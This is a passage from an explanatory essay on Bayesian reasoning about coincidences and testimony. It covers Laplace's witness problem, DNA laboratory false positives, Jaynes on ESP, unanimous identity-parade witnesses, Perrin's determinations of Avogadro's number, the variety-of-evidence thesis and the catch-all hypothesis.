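Jaynes found the same idea in Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, first published in 1814. Laplace imagines a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten. Someone draws one number from an urn containing a thousand, and the witness announces that it was 79. The chance of drawing 79 was only one in a thousand, yet the probability that it was drawn is 9/10, the witness's general reliability. A lying witness could have named any of 999 wrong numbers, so a lie was just as unlikely to produce the announcement of 79 as the draw was to produce the number.

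Now suppose the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces a white ball. The draw again had one chance in a thousand. But if the witness saw a black ball and lied, the only false answer available was "white", so a lie would always produce this announcement. The probability that the ball was white is 9/1008, or slightly less than 1%. With a million balls in the urn, it would be about one in 111,000.

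A report that number 79 came up also becomes suspicious if the witness has something to gain from it. Laplace supposes that a lying witness would pick 79 one time in nine because of a large stake on that number. The probability that 79 really came up then drops from 90% to 7.5%. As with Mrs Stewart, an improbable event is hard to believe on someone's word when a false report would be easy to explain.

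Laplace applies this to miracles, which he thinks would need an immense weight of testimony. He says that people who report miracles without it reduce the belief they hope to inspire. If he means belief in the miracle itself, his own example doesn't support him. The announcement raises the probability of a white ball almost ninefold, from one in a thousand to nearly nine in a thousand. Trust in the witness falls instead, since the witness is now almost certainly lying. A report makes an event less probable only if the witness is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. Laplace also gives such a case, in which a witness is right only four times in ten about which of two numbers came up. With the priors in the table, the report about Mrs Stewart raises the probability of telepathy, as the announcement does for the white ball, but leaves it very low.

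### DNA matches and laboratory errors

Nobody has measured how often telepathy experiments go wrong, but forensic laboratories have some record of their mistakes, and a DNA match is a coincidence that is very unlikely to occur by chance. When a suspect's DNA profile matches a sample from a crime scene, the jury typically hears the random match probability, the chance that an unrelated person would have the same profile. Laboratories that compare ten or more sites in the DNA often report a probability of about one in a billion.

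Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, calculate how strong the evidence from a reported match is when the laboratory might also report a match between profiles that differ. Let S be the hypothesis that the sample came from the suspect, and R the laboratory's report of a match. If S is true, the profiles match, and we can assume that a competent laboratory will report the match, so P(R|S) is 1.

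If S is false, the report can come about in two ways. The suspect may happen to share the profile, which has the random match probability, RMP. Otherwise the profiles differ, with probability 1 − RMP, and the laboratory reports a match anyway, with the false positive probability, FPP. Adding the two gives P(R|not-S), and the likelihood ratio is:

1 / [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)]

With a random match probability (RMP) of one in a billion and no errors, the likelihood ratio is a billion. If the false positive probability (FPP) is one in a thousand, the ratio falls to almost exactly 1,000. With the same FPP, an RMP of one in a million would give 999, so a profile a thousand times rarer adds almost nothing. The ratio is again limited to 1 / P(D|not-H). *False positives in DNA identification 3*, a statistics blog post, reports that an FPP of 2% lowers a ratio of 100 million to 50 and a ratio of 100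 to 34.

The effect on a verdict depends on the other evidence. Thompson and colleagues use prior odds of 2 to 1 that the suspect is the source for what may be a typical sexual assault case sent for testing. They use 1 to 1,000 for a "cold hit", where the police found the suspect by searching a database and have almost no other evidence. The posterior odds below all assume an RMP of one in a billion.

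| Prior odds | No false positives | FPP 1 in 10,000 | FPP 1 in 1,000 | FPP 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 billion | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 1 to 10 | 100 million | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 to 100 | 10 million | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 million | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the match makes the suspect almost certainly the source at any of these error rates. In the last row, an error rate of one in a thousand leaves even odds that the suspect is the source, and at one in a hundred the suspect is probably not the source, even though only one person in a billion has the profile. When Thompson and colleagues wrote, commentators generally put the overall rate of false positives between these two figures. Thompson and colleagues warn that special precautions could lower the rate in a particular case. They also warn that the data for estimating it were poor, because analysts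 usually knew when they were taking a proficiency test and the test samples may have been easier than real ones.

The chance that a reported match is real depends on the prior odds as well as the error rate, as with the HIV test. In the last row of the table, a match reported at an error rate of 1% has only about one chance in eleven of being real. Thompson and colleagues use the term "false positive fallacy" for the mistake of treating such a match as 99% certain. Yet many courts refused to admit a DNA match without a sound estimate of the RMP, while none had rejected one for lack of a sound estimate of the FPP. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Presentation of DNA evidence* reports a suggestion that match probabilities are irrelevant, or unfairly prejudicial, when they are far smaller than the FPP.

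The limit applies only to errors that would still produce a match if the profile were more detailed. In 1993 an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of raping an eleven-year-old girl, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had not fully separated the attacker's DNA from the girl's, and the mixture happened to look like Durham's type on a test of a single gene. More extensive tests later excluded him, and he left prison in 1997. A mixture is much less likely to match someone at ten sites than at one, so a more detailed profile reduces the risk of this kind of error.

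Comparing more sites does not rule out a match caused by swapped samples. In 1995 Cellmark Diagnostics admitted that it had switched samples and so wrongly reported that a rape defendant's profile matched DNA taken from the victim. Both samples were the victim's, so the profiles would have matched however many sites the analysts had compared.

Thompson and colleagues do not separate these cases in their formula, but a later forensic textbook by Buckleton, Bright and Taylor does. As the blog post *False positives* explains, the textbook distinguishes the probability that an error occurs from the probability that it results in a reported match. If errors occur once in a thousand cases but only a tenth of them would produce a match, the ratio can rise to about 10,000. So a general feeling that laboratories make mistakes isn't enough to calculate a ceiling, because the calculation requires how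 often they make mistakes that would lead to this particular result.

### The charge of dogmatism

This reasoning seems to let people dismiss any evidence for a conclusion they dislike. Whatever the experimenters report, a doubter can say that they probably cheated or made a mistake, and can say so more confidently when the report is more impressive.

Jaynes denies that his disbelief in Mrs Stewart's telepathy is dogmatic. In *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), the chapter that contains her case, he calls a prior of zero for ESP too dogmatic, since no evidence could raise it. He finds his own prior with a method from I. J. Good, which is to imagine an experiment where ESP and chance are the only possibilities and ask how much evidence would leave us undecided. Suppose someone tries to guess which number from 1 to 10 we have written down, and perfect ESP would always succeed. Each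 correct guess multiplies the odds of ESP by ten, so a person who would be undecided after ten correct guesses in a row must have started with a prior of about one in ten billion, which is Jaynes's figure.

Evidence can overcome a prior like that, and Mrs Stewart's score would have done so many times over if deception had been impossible. The obstacle is the rival, so the way to persuade Jaynes is to produce evidence that deception would not. If deception makes the evidence k times as probable as H does, the ceiling becomes:

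P(H) / [P(H) + k × P(D)]

When k is 1, this is the original formula. If a new experiment has a safeguard that would stop 99 out of 100 deceptions, k is 0.01, and with the earlier priors the ceiling for telepathy rises from one in ten million to one in 100,000. Four such safeguards, if they worked independently, would reduce k to one in 100 million, and the odds of telepathy over deception after a successful experiment could then reach 10 to 1. In practice, a cheat who can get past one safeguard may well get past the next, so the improvement would be smaller.

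Jaynes gives two examples of claims that overcame this kind of disbelief. When Laplace was young, educated people did not believe in meteorites. Few had seen one fall, and stones from the sky sounded preposterous to anyone who knew the laws of mechanics. Reports from country people did little to change this, since ignorance and superstition could explain them. In 1803 meteorites fell at Laigle in France, and the physicist Biot and other scientists studied the fragments, which superstition would not normally produce. Educated opinion changed, including Laplace's own.

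The other example comes from research that Jaynes and G. L. Bretthorst did for Bretthorst's 1987 doctoral thesis. They developed a Bayesian method for finding the frequencies in a signal, such as one from nuclear magnetic resonance. Its resolution was orders of magnitude better than that of the usual methods. Jaynes thinks people would have believed a claimed improvement of 50% at once. The true claim was so large that colleagues found it more probable that he and Bretthorst were charlatans. The method won acceptance after they published many analyses and gave away their computer programs, so that doubters could try it on data they chose themselves. A charlatan could have faked the published examples, but would have found it much harder to fake results on data someone else had picked.

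The doubters were wrong in both cases, and Jaynes accepts that people can tell the truth and still be disbelieved by others who are reasoning consistently. The ceiling limits how strongly we should believe a claim on the evidence so far, and a true claim may stay below it for decades if nobody finds a way to test the rival.

Ruling out one form of deception may not help much. Suppose that tricks by Mrs Stewart account for half of the one-in-a-thousand prior, and errors or fraud by the experimenters for the other half. Putting her in a sealed room, where no mirror would help, eliminates the first half. If she still scores well, the ceiling on the probability of telepathy only doubles, to two in ten million. To make telepathy probable, an experiment has to rule out nearly all the rival explanations.

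The statistician Persi Diaconis, who is also a professional magician, described how far ESP research was from ruling out rival explanations. Mayo's *Statistics and ESP research (Diaconis)* quotes his 1978 article, in which he says he had personal contact with more than a dozen paranormal experiments. Common problems included cheating by the subjects and cues that they picked up unconsciously. Published reports rarely revealed such problems, so he recommended having magicians and psychologists watch the experiments. He also describes an innocent error in the Zenith Radio experiment, in which listeners mailed in their guesses at a random sequence of cards. The success rate looked highly significant, but the calculation assumed that each listener guessed at random. People asked to make up a sequence tend to favor certain patterns, so if the target happens to fit a popular one, many listeners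 will be right at once without telepathy or cheating.

Diaconis mentions that ESP is supposed to appear only sporadically and to need a friendly environment. If ESP disappears when strangers impose strict controls, then ESP and deception both predict failure under strict controls and success under loose ones. Tightening the controls therefore cannot distinguish them, and the possibility of deception still limits how strongly a success can support ESP.

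A doubter can do the same. "She used a mirror" predicts that the success will stop in a sealed room, so an experiment can count against it. But "there was some trick" predicts nothing definite, so a doubter can maintain it after every new safeguard without ever lowering k. In that case the charge of dogmatism is justified. Good's method offers some protection, because it requires people to decide how much evidence would persuade them before they see any. Doubters could likewise state beforehand which safeguards they would accept and how much each would reduce the probability of deception.

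The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who wrote the post about Diaconis, doubts that assigning priors to experimental flaws is useful. She would rather find out directly whether a particular flaw occurred. If a subject may have switched the film in a camera, she would keep him away from the camera and see what happens. A Bayesian commenter replied that using the known flaws and tricks this way approximates the full calculation well. Both approaches lead to much the same experiments. Mayo is right that the priors for flaws are mostly guesswork, and an experimenter can't learn what to fix from "I give ESP a low prior." But the calculation does show why keeping the subject away from the camera is better than collecting another thousand photographs.

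Good wrote, in a passage quoted in *I. J. Good corner* (2025), that claims of ESP would win general acceptance if other experimenters could readily repeat the results. Laplace's standard was similar. He would not believe a man who said that a hundred dice had all landed on the same face. If he had seen it himself, he would accept it despite its extreme improbability, but only after examining the circumstances carefully and hearing from other witnesses. Other witnesses and laboratories make deception less plausible because they would all have to be lying or mistaken in the same way, unless one shared error could mislead them all.

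## Agreement among many results

Suppose a theory says that six different experiments all measure one quantity, and predicts that each will give the value 7. Six laboratories each run a different one of these experiments, and all six get 7. If the theory is false, the experiments are unrelated, and each was equally likely to give any of ten values. The probability that one experiment matches the prediction by chance is then 0.1, and the probability that all six do appears to be one in a million.

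### When likelihood ratios multiply

That figure is correct only if the results are independent when the theory is false. Two results E1 and E2 are conditionally independent given a hypothesis H if:

P(E1 and E2|H) = P(E1|H) × P(E2|H)

In other words, for someone who already assumes H, learning one result does not change the probability of the other. With more than two results, the same rule must hold for every selection of them.

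Someone who is unsure about the theory shouldn't treat the six results as unconditionally independent. A 7 from one laboratory makes the theory more probable, and so makes a 7 from the next more probable. If the results are conditionally independent, this is the only connection between them.

If the results are conditionally independent given H, and also given not-H, their likelihood ratios multiply:

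P(E1 and E2|H) / P(E1 and E2|not-H) = [P(E1|H) / P(E1|not-H)] × [P(E2|H) / P(E2|not-H)]

This is why agreement seems such strong evidence. The theory gives each 7 a probability of 1, so each result has a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1, and six together have a ratio of a million to 1. A theory with a prior probability of one in a thousand would then have a posterior of 99.9%.

Independence given not-H is the harder condition to meet, because not-H includes several different hypotheses. Suppose that all six experiments involve weighing something, and that the laboratories use the same make of balance. The prior probability that the theory is false and a fault in these balances pushes every result to 7 is 0.01. That leaves 0.989 for the hypothesis that the theory is false and the results would match only by chance.

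The results are conditionally independent given faulty balances, and also given chance, but not when either could be the explanation. Each 7 makes it more probable that the balances are faulty, which makes another 7 more probable. If the theory is false, one result of 7 has a probability of 0.109, so six would have a probability of about 1.7 in a million if they were independent. Their actual probability is about 0.01, or 6,000 times higher, nearly all of it from the possibility that the balances are faulty. Faulty balances are an example of a shared error, a single fault or bias that makes several apparently independent results agree.

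### More results and more methods

The table shows the posteriors as the results come in. In the last four rows, the laboratories measure the quantity with light instead of balances.

| Weighing results | Optical results | Chance | Faulty balances | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0 | 8.2% | 83.4% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 0 | under 0.01% | 90.9% | 9.1% |
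| 20 | 0 | under 0.01% | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 1 | under 0.01% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 2 | under 0.01% | 9.8% | 90.2% |
| 6 | 4 | under 0.01% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 6 | 6 | under 0.01% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

Six weighings raise the theory's probability to about 9%. It can't rise above that as long as faulty balances would make the results just as likely, so fourteen more weighings make no visible difference.

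A fault in the balances cannot affect the optical experiments. If the theory is false, the optical experiments could all give 7 because their own instruments are faulty, or by chance, which quickly becomes very improbable as experiments accumulate. Suppose the optical instruments have a 0.01 probability of being biased, and a bias is equally likely to favor any of the ten values. The probability that they are biased towards 7 is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. Multiplying this by the 0.01 for faulty balances gives 0.00001, compared with 0.001 for the theory. The odds are 100 to 1 in the theory's favor, a probability of about 99%.

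A single optical result raises the theory's probability from 9% to 50%, which no number of weighings could have done. But further optical results soon add little too, and they cannot raise the probability above 99%. Going higher would require another method with different faults.

The 99% depends on the assumption that the faults are unconnected. Perhaps both methods need the same temperature correction, and an error in it would push weighings and optical results alike towards 7. Let s be the probability that whatever misled the weighings also misleads the optical experiments in the same direction. After many results of both kinds, the posterior of the theory is:

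0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01 × s)

The posterior is 99% when s is 0.001, as in the table, but only 50% when s is 0.1 and 17% when s is 0.5.

### Unanimous witnesses

Each weighing either raised the probability of the theory or left it unchanged. But further agreement sometimes makes a hypothesis less probable. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show in *Too good to be true* how this can happen in an identity parade, where each witness tries to pick the culprit out of a line of people.

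The error rates come from experiments in which people watched a simulated crime. When the culprit was in the lineup, 52% of witnesses picked him, and when he was absent, 80% picked someone. If these mistaken picks are spread evenly over a lineup of six, an innocent suspect has about a 13% chance of being picked.

Gunn and colleagues then allow a small probability, c, that the whole parade is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only one who fits the description. They assume that each witness at a biased parade picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty. With a prior of 50% for guilt, the odds of guilt after n witnesses have all picked the suspect are:

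[(1 − c) × 0.52^n + c × 0.9^n] / [(1 − c) × 0.133^n + c × 0.9^n]

The table gives the resulting probability of guilt.

| Unanimous witnesses | No biased parades | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

If one identity parade in a hundred is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. If only one in ten thousand is biased, it peaks at five, and ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

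The probability of guilt falls because a biased parade makes unanimity more likely than guilt does, much as contaminated strips made positives more likely than a careless kitchen did. Ten witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect at about one in 700 fair parades, but they would all pick the suspect, guilty or not, at about one in three biased ones. Once bias is almost certain, the identifications are no longer evidence of guilt, and its probability returns to the prior of 50%.

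Some disagreement would make the case stronger. If six witnesses out of ten pick the suspect, the same model gives a probability of guilt above 99%, even if one parade in a hundred is biased. A biased parade would very rarely produce four witnesses out of ten who don't pick him.

Gunn and colleagues think the Talmud shows an early understanding of this effect. It says that if all the judges of the Sanhedrin, who numbered 23 in most capital cases, find a defendant guilty, he must go free. They calculate that with plausible error rates this rule would have made false convictions less likely. But the reason given in the passage they quote is that the court must wait until the next day in case new points for the defence turn up, which has little to do with bias.

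Victoria University of Wellington's *PhD helps us understand juror decision making and wrongful convictions* (2021) describes a real case of unanimous error. Around the turn of the twentieth century, 22 women who had been defrauded in London viewed line-ups, and all of them picked out Adolf Beck. The judge called the evidence of identity "absolutely overwhelming". Beck spent five years in prison for crimes he had not committed. Three years after his release, five more women identified him as the culprit in similar crimes.

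The calculation depends heavily on how often many witnesses make the same mistake, and Beck's case shows only that it can happen. *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, complains that the paper contains no data on police line-ups and that people were too willing to apply its results to real ones. The complaint is fair, because although the 52% and the 80% come from experiments, the 90% and the two rates of bias are assumptions.

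The model also treats an identity parade as either completely fair or so biased that witnesses are equally likely to pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. Gunn and colleagues consider a milder fault in their simpler example, a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. If a contaminated pot still tests positive slightly more often when it is British, then as positive results accumulate, the probability of British origin falls at first but eventually rises again towards certainty. The number of witnesses at which confidence peaks therefore depends on the model's assumptions, and a court could not rely on it.

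Their last example has better figures. Cryptographic software often needs large prime numbers, and it can check them with a test that detects a non-prime at least three times in four. A non-prime therefore has at most a 1 in 4^k chance of passing k rounds, which for 64 rounds is 1 in 2^128, a common standard of security. But memory chips sometimes flip a bit at random, and one flipped bit in the program could make it accept every number. Using error rates that Google reported, they put the probability of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion for a program that has been in memory for a month. After about 21 rounds, the test itself is less likely to err than that, so further rounds achieve almost nothing, and error-correcting memory would help far more.

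### Perrin and Avogadro's number

The best-known argument from agreement in the history of science concerns atoms. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Jean Perrin compared different methods of determining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole, which is chemists' standard unit of amount. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, thirteen methods agreed closely, and this convinced physicists that atoms and molecules are real.

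Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, describes two of the ways to find Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole. One uses Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a gas or liquid. A scientist watches smoke particles under a microscope and works out their average kinetic energy. If the smoke and the gas are in thermal equilibrium, the gas molecules have the same average energy. The scientist can then calculate the mass of one molecule from this energy and the molecules' average speed, which other experiments measure. Dividing the mass of a mole of the gas by the mass of one molecule gives Avogadro's number.

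The other method uses electrolysis. An electric current through a solution of a silver salt deposits silver on one electrode, and depositing a mole of silver takes 96,487 coulombs of charge. If each silver ion carries the charge of one electron, 1.602 × 10^-19 coulombs, then a mole contains about 6.02 × 10^23 ions. The measurements on smoke particles give the same number, within experimental error. Salmon says that without atoms this agreement would be as miraculous as if California's grape harvest always equalled the number of coffee beans grown in Brazil.

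His argument relies on the principle of the common cause, which he took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two things happen together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, we should look for something that causes both. When all the students in a dormitory fall ill on the same night, we suspect the food. Reichenbach defined C as a common cause of A and B if each is more probable with C than without it, and if A and B are independent given C and also given not-C. For example, colorblindness in one brother makes it more probable in another, but not if we already know that their mother carries the gene.

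Salmon came to think this definition was too narrow, after criticism from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. When a photon hits an electron, their energies afterwards must add up to a fixed total. If a particular photon energy has a probability of 0.1 given the collision, so does the matching electron energy. The two always occur together, so their joint probability given the collision is also 0.1, rather than the 0.01 that independence would require. Conditional independence can therefore fail whether the favored hypothesis is true or false. In this case, someone who has measured the photon's energy learns nothing more about the collision by measuring the electron's.

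In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, van Fraassen (2008) also rejects the usual account of what Perrin achieved. He points out that Perrin's experiments count as measurements of Avogadro's number only if we assume the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules. Perrin had to suppose, for instance, that a visible grain in a liquid has the same average energy as a molecule, and he admitted that nobody could assert this without hesitation. His models also treated molecules as perfectly hard, elastic spheres, although other research had already shown that they could not be.

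On van Fraassen's reading, Perrin took the existence of atoms for granted and solved a different problem. A good theory needs some way to determine each of its quantities by measurement, and different ways must give the same value. Scientists had struggled for a century to meet this requirement for the atomic theory, and Perrin finally did. That gave physicists good reason to keep working with atoms, but van Fraassen thinks it strange to read Perrin's success as independent evidence that atoms exist.

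One reply is that agreement was not guaranteed, even for someone who assumed the theory. In the 1820s the chemist Dumas measured vapor densities that seemed impossible to reconcile with Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules. The simplest kinetic models predicted a ratio of 1.67 between two specific heats of a gas, but experiments gave 1.4. Van Fraassen reports these failures himself and agrees that Perrin's results could have conflicted. A false assumption in all thirteen calculations explains their agreement only if it would have distorted them all to the same number. The assumption about grains could have distorted the Brownian results, but the calculation from electrolysis doesn't use it.

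Nancy Cartwright's account of the case avoids the trouble with the hard spheres. As Mayo (1986) explains, Cartwright thinks Perrin inferred only the most probable cause of his results, not the truth of any particular theory about it. We can therefore conclude that there are molecules, and roughly how many, while accepting that Perrin's picture of them was wrong.

But some rival explanations predict the agreement as well as the atomic hypothesis does. Perrin noted that Avogadro's number can be eliminated from the results. If one law expresses it in terms of Brownian motion and another in terms of radium, equating the two expressions gives a law that connects the observable quantities directly. Someone could accept all such laws and deny that there are atoms. This position also predicts that further methods will agree, so the odds between it and the atomic hypothesis depend on the priors. The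 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Salmon later combined the common-cause principle with Bayes' theorem, and argued that hypotheses with a common cause deserve higher priors than those that leave the agreement a mere coincidence. That seems reasonable, but a critic who regards the connecting laws as basic facts of nature would deny that they leave any coincidence to explain.

Philosophers still disagree about how much the number of methods mattered, as *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers’ Stories* (2020) describes. The example of the balances suggests that the number matters less than how different the methods are. Thirteen studies of Brownian motion would have been much weaker evidence than one study of Brownian motion and one of electrolysis.

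### Different sources of error

Most scientists and philosophers accept that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence. Experiments can differ in many ways, though, and most of the differences don't matter. For example, repeating the weighings in another city on the same make of balance adds very little.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, discusses a definition that picks out the differences that matter. Evidence is varied to the extent that its sources do not share possible reasons for being unreliable. His example is two experiments, OPERA and ICARUS, that could test whether neutrinos travel faster than light. They used different detectors, so a fault in one would not affect the other experiment. But both received their neutrinos from the same beam at CERN, so an error about the beam could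 have made both results wrong.

Even on this definition, variety does not always help. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed this using a model in which unreliable instruments give random answers. Suppose an instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it gives a positive at random one time in five. Two positives from one instrument favor the hypothesis over its negation by 3.8 to 1, but one positive from each of two such instruments favors it by only 2.4 to 1. The repeated result is stronger because a random instrument would give two positives only one time in 25, so getting two is also evidence that the instrument works.

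Claveau objects that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. Suppose one in five unreliable instruments always gives a positive and the rest never do. A second positive from the same instrument then adds no evidence, so the ratio stays at 1.6 to 1, while positives from two different instruments still give 2.4 to 1. Contaminated strips, swapped DNA samples and unfair identity parades are closer to this case than to random error, so using varied sources usually helps against the rival explanations that limit arguments from coincidence.

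Claveau's model also has exceptions when sources are partly independent. Claveau and Grenier say these arise only if the sources are very likely to be unreliable. Landes (2021), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that they depend on a poor measure of independence. Osimani and Landes, in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, allow for both bias and random error and find that variety helps in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased.

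To judge how varied a body of evidence is, we have to ask what could have gone wrong with each result and whether the same problem could have affected the others. Witnesses who have never met may still have viewed the same unfair police lineup, and safety tests of an AI system may all contain the same clues that it is being tested. Any estimate of how many sources of error two methods share can include only those that somebody has thought of.

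## Explanations that nobody has formulated

Philosophers can't list explanations that nobody has thought of, so they group them under the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses is true. For example, a patient's symptoms may come from a disease that nobody has identified yet. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once researchers identify the disease, it joins the list of hypotheses, and the catch-all covers only the diseases that are still unknown.

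### The missing likelihood

Adding the catch-all makes the list of hypotheses complete, but P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, then includes the term P(E|catch-all) × P(catch-all). To find a hypothesis's likelihood, we work out how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. As Wenmackers and Romeijn point out, the catch-all has no content except that the listed hypotheses are false, so we can't do this for it. Without its likelihood, we can't calculate P(E) or the posterior. The odds form of Bayes' theorem has the same gap, because not-H includes the catch-all.

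Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, calls the likelihood of the evidence under the catch-all hypothesis totally intractable. The catch-all includes every theory scientists will discover, so we would have to guess the future history of science to estimate this likelihood.

Some unformulated hypotheses would make the evidence certain. In a textbook chapter on confirmation, the philosophers Earman and Salmon illustrate this with Boyle's law, which says that the volume of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its pressure. A gas fills one cubic foot at a pressure of one atmosphere and half a cubic foot at two. Those measurements fit both Boyle's law and a straight line. A third measurement, of a third of a cubic foot at three atmospheres, rules out the straight line, but infinitely many other curves pass through all three points.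 However many measurements we make, other curves will fit them. But the catch-all's likelihood is an average over all the hypotheses it contains, so we can infer very little about it from the fact that some of them have a likelihood of 1.

Another approach is to estimate P(E) directly, by asking how surprising the evidence is. Salmon considers the Poisson bright spot, which the wave theory of light predicts will appear in the middle of a round object's shadow. Anyone who knew no optics would think such a spot very improbable. When Salmon showed an introductory class the spot in a ball bearing's shadow, one student inspected the bearing because he suspected it had a hole through it.

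Someone evaluating the wave theory can't use the naive person's estimate, though. If the theory has a prior of 20% and implies that the spot will appear, P(E) is at least 20%. The rest of P(E) depends on how probable the spot is if the wave theory is false, which is the quantity we were trying to avoid estimating. The student's suspicion also shows that a surprising event can have more than one possible explanation.

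We could remove the problem by giving the catch-all a prior of zero, but then no evidence could ever show that the list was incomplete. The philosopher Abner Shimony, from whom Salmon takes the term, recommends giving the catch-all a fairly high prior and the theories people have proposed fairly low ones, because science has turned out to be difficult. He doesn't think the catch-all's prior should be a definite number, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree.

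### How far the posterior can vary

The missing likelihood must lie between 0 and 1, so we can calculate the posterior for each value it might have. Suppose two hypotheses, H1 and H2, have priors of 0.6 and 0.3, which leaves 0.1 for the catch-all. The table shows the posterior of H1 for two pieces of evidence. The first has a probability of 0.5 under H1 and 0.05 under H2, and the second has a probability of one in a million under H1 and one in a billion under H2.

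| Likelihood of the catch-all | Posterior of H1, first piece of evidence | Posterior of H1, second piece of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 99.95% |
| 1 in a billion | 95.2% | 99.93% |
| 1 in a million | 95.2% | 85.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95.2% | 5.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 94.9% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 72.3% | 0.0006% |

The posterior probability of H1 is between 72% and 95% after the first piece of evidence, whatever the catch-all predicts. After the second, it can be almost anything between 0% and 100%, even though that evidence favors H1 over H2 by 1,000 to 1 and the first favors it by only 10 to 1. Someone who looked only at the listed hypotheses would think the second much more decisive.

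To see why, multiply the prior of each listed hypothesis by its likelihood and call the total L. Let c be the prior of the catch-all. The posterior of H1 then lies between these limits:

P(E|H1) × P(H1) / (L + c) and P(E|H1) × P(H1) / L

The upper limit is 1 + c/L times the lower one. For the first piece of evidence, L is 0.315, so the limits differ by a factor of 1.3. For the second, L is about 0.0000006, so they differ by a factor of about 170,000. We would need a prior for the catch-all below about one in 14 million to guarantee H1 a posterior of 90% on the second piece of evidence, and it is hard to imagine anyone being that sure that their list of explanations is complete.

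The missing likelihood therefore matters most when L is small compared with c. This happens when every listed hypothesis makes the evidence improbable, or when the only one that predicts it well has a tiny prior, as telepathy does in the case of Mrs Stewart. If Jaynes had listed only telepathy and chance, even a small catch-all could have accounted for her score more easily than either.

The restaurant inspector is in a similar position before she thinks of the strips. Suppose she gives a prior of 0.699 to a careful kitchen, 0.3 to a careless one and 0.001 to "something else". After five positives, the posterior for a careless kitchen is between 9% and more than 99.9999%, depending on how probable five positives are under "something else". Whatever that probability is, she can reject a careful kitchen as the explanation, but she has no good basis for saying that the kitchen is careless.

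She could narrow the range of explanations without working out what else might have happened. If she tests a dish she knows is clean, any fault that turns every strip positive will show up, whatever its cause. This test only detects faults that would also affect the clean dish, so it wouldn't detect someone tampering with the restaurant's food.

Low likelihoods alone aren't a sign that the right explanation is missing from the list. Every listed hypothesis also gives a particular jumbled sequence of twenty coin tosses a very low probability, but so does the catch-all, since we have no reason to think an unknown cause would favor that jumble over the others. Wenmackers and Romeijn say in a footnote that scientists typically introduce a new theory when all the existing ones gave the evidence a very low probability and more probable evidence had seemed possible. Five positive strips meet both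 conditions, but the jumble fails the second because every other sequence was about as improbable.

Nineteenth-century optics is an example. Physicists asked how probable each phenomenon was if light consisted of waves, and how probable if it consisted of particles. Salmon says they did not seriously consider how probable a phenomenon was if both theories were false. In 1831 the physicist David Brewster described a phenomenon he had discovered that fitted neither theory. When sunlight passes through certain gases, dark lines appear in its spectrum because the gas blocks light of precise wavelengths and lets through light of only slightly different wavelengths.

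Brewster thought the lines counted against the wave theory, but the particle theory he preferred couldn't explain them either. The lines turned out to depend on the structure of atoms, and related problems helped to overthrow classical physics around 1900. Salmon thinks that, in hindsight, the catch-all already looked very strong in Brewster's time. A physicist in 1831 could have noticed that both theories made the lines improbable, but had no way to work out what the right theory would look like.

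### Damn strange coincidences

Many arguments in science and philosophy nevertheless assume that the missing likelihood is low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, the Victorian philosopher William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes mainly impress the ignorant. That seems too dismissive, since a correct prediction does count against chance. But Whewell's argument omits the possibility that a false theory predicts the result correctly because it resembles the true one in some respects.

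The psychologist Paul Meehl made a similar argument in 1990. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025) quotes him as saying that people who want to understand causes should "not attribute orderliness to a damn strange coincidence." He derives from this what he calls Salmon's principle, after Wesley Salmon. Under this principle, a theory earns credit, or "money in the bank", by predicting observations that would be a damn strange coincidence if there were no such theory.

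Meehl asked when scientists should keep a theory after one of its predictions fails. They can usually blame an auxiliary assumption, such as the accuracy of an instrument, but he thought this reasonable only for a theory with a strong record of success. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* explains that such a record may justify the defense because it suggests that the core of the theory is close to the truth.

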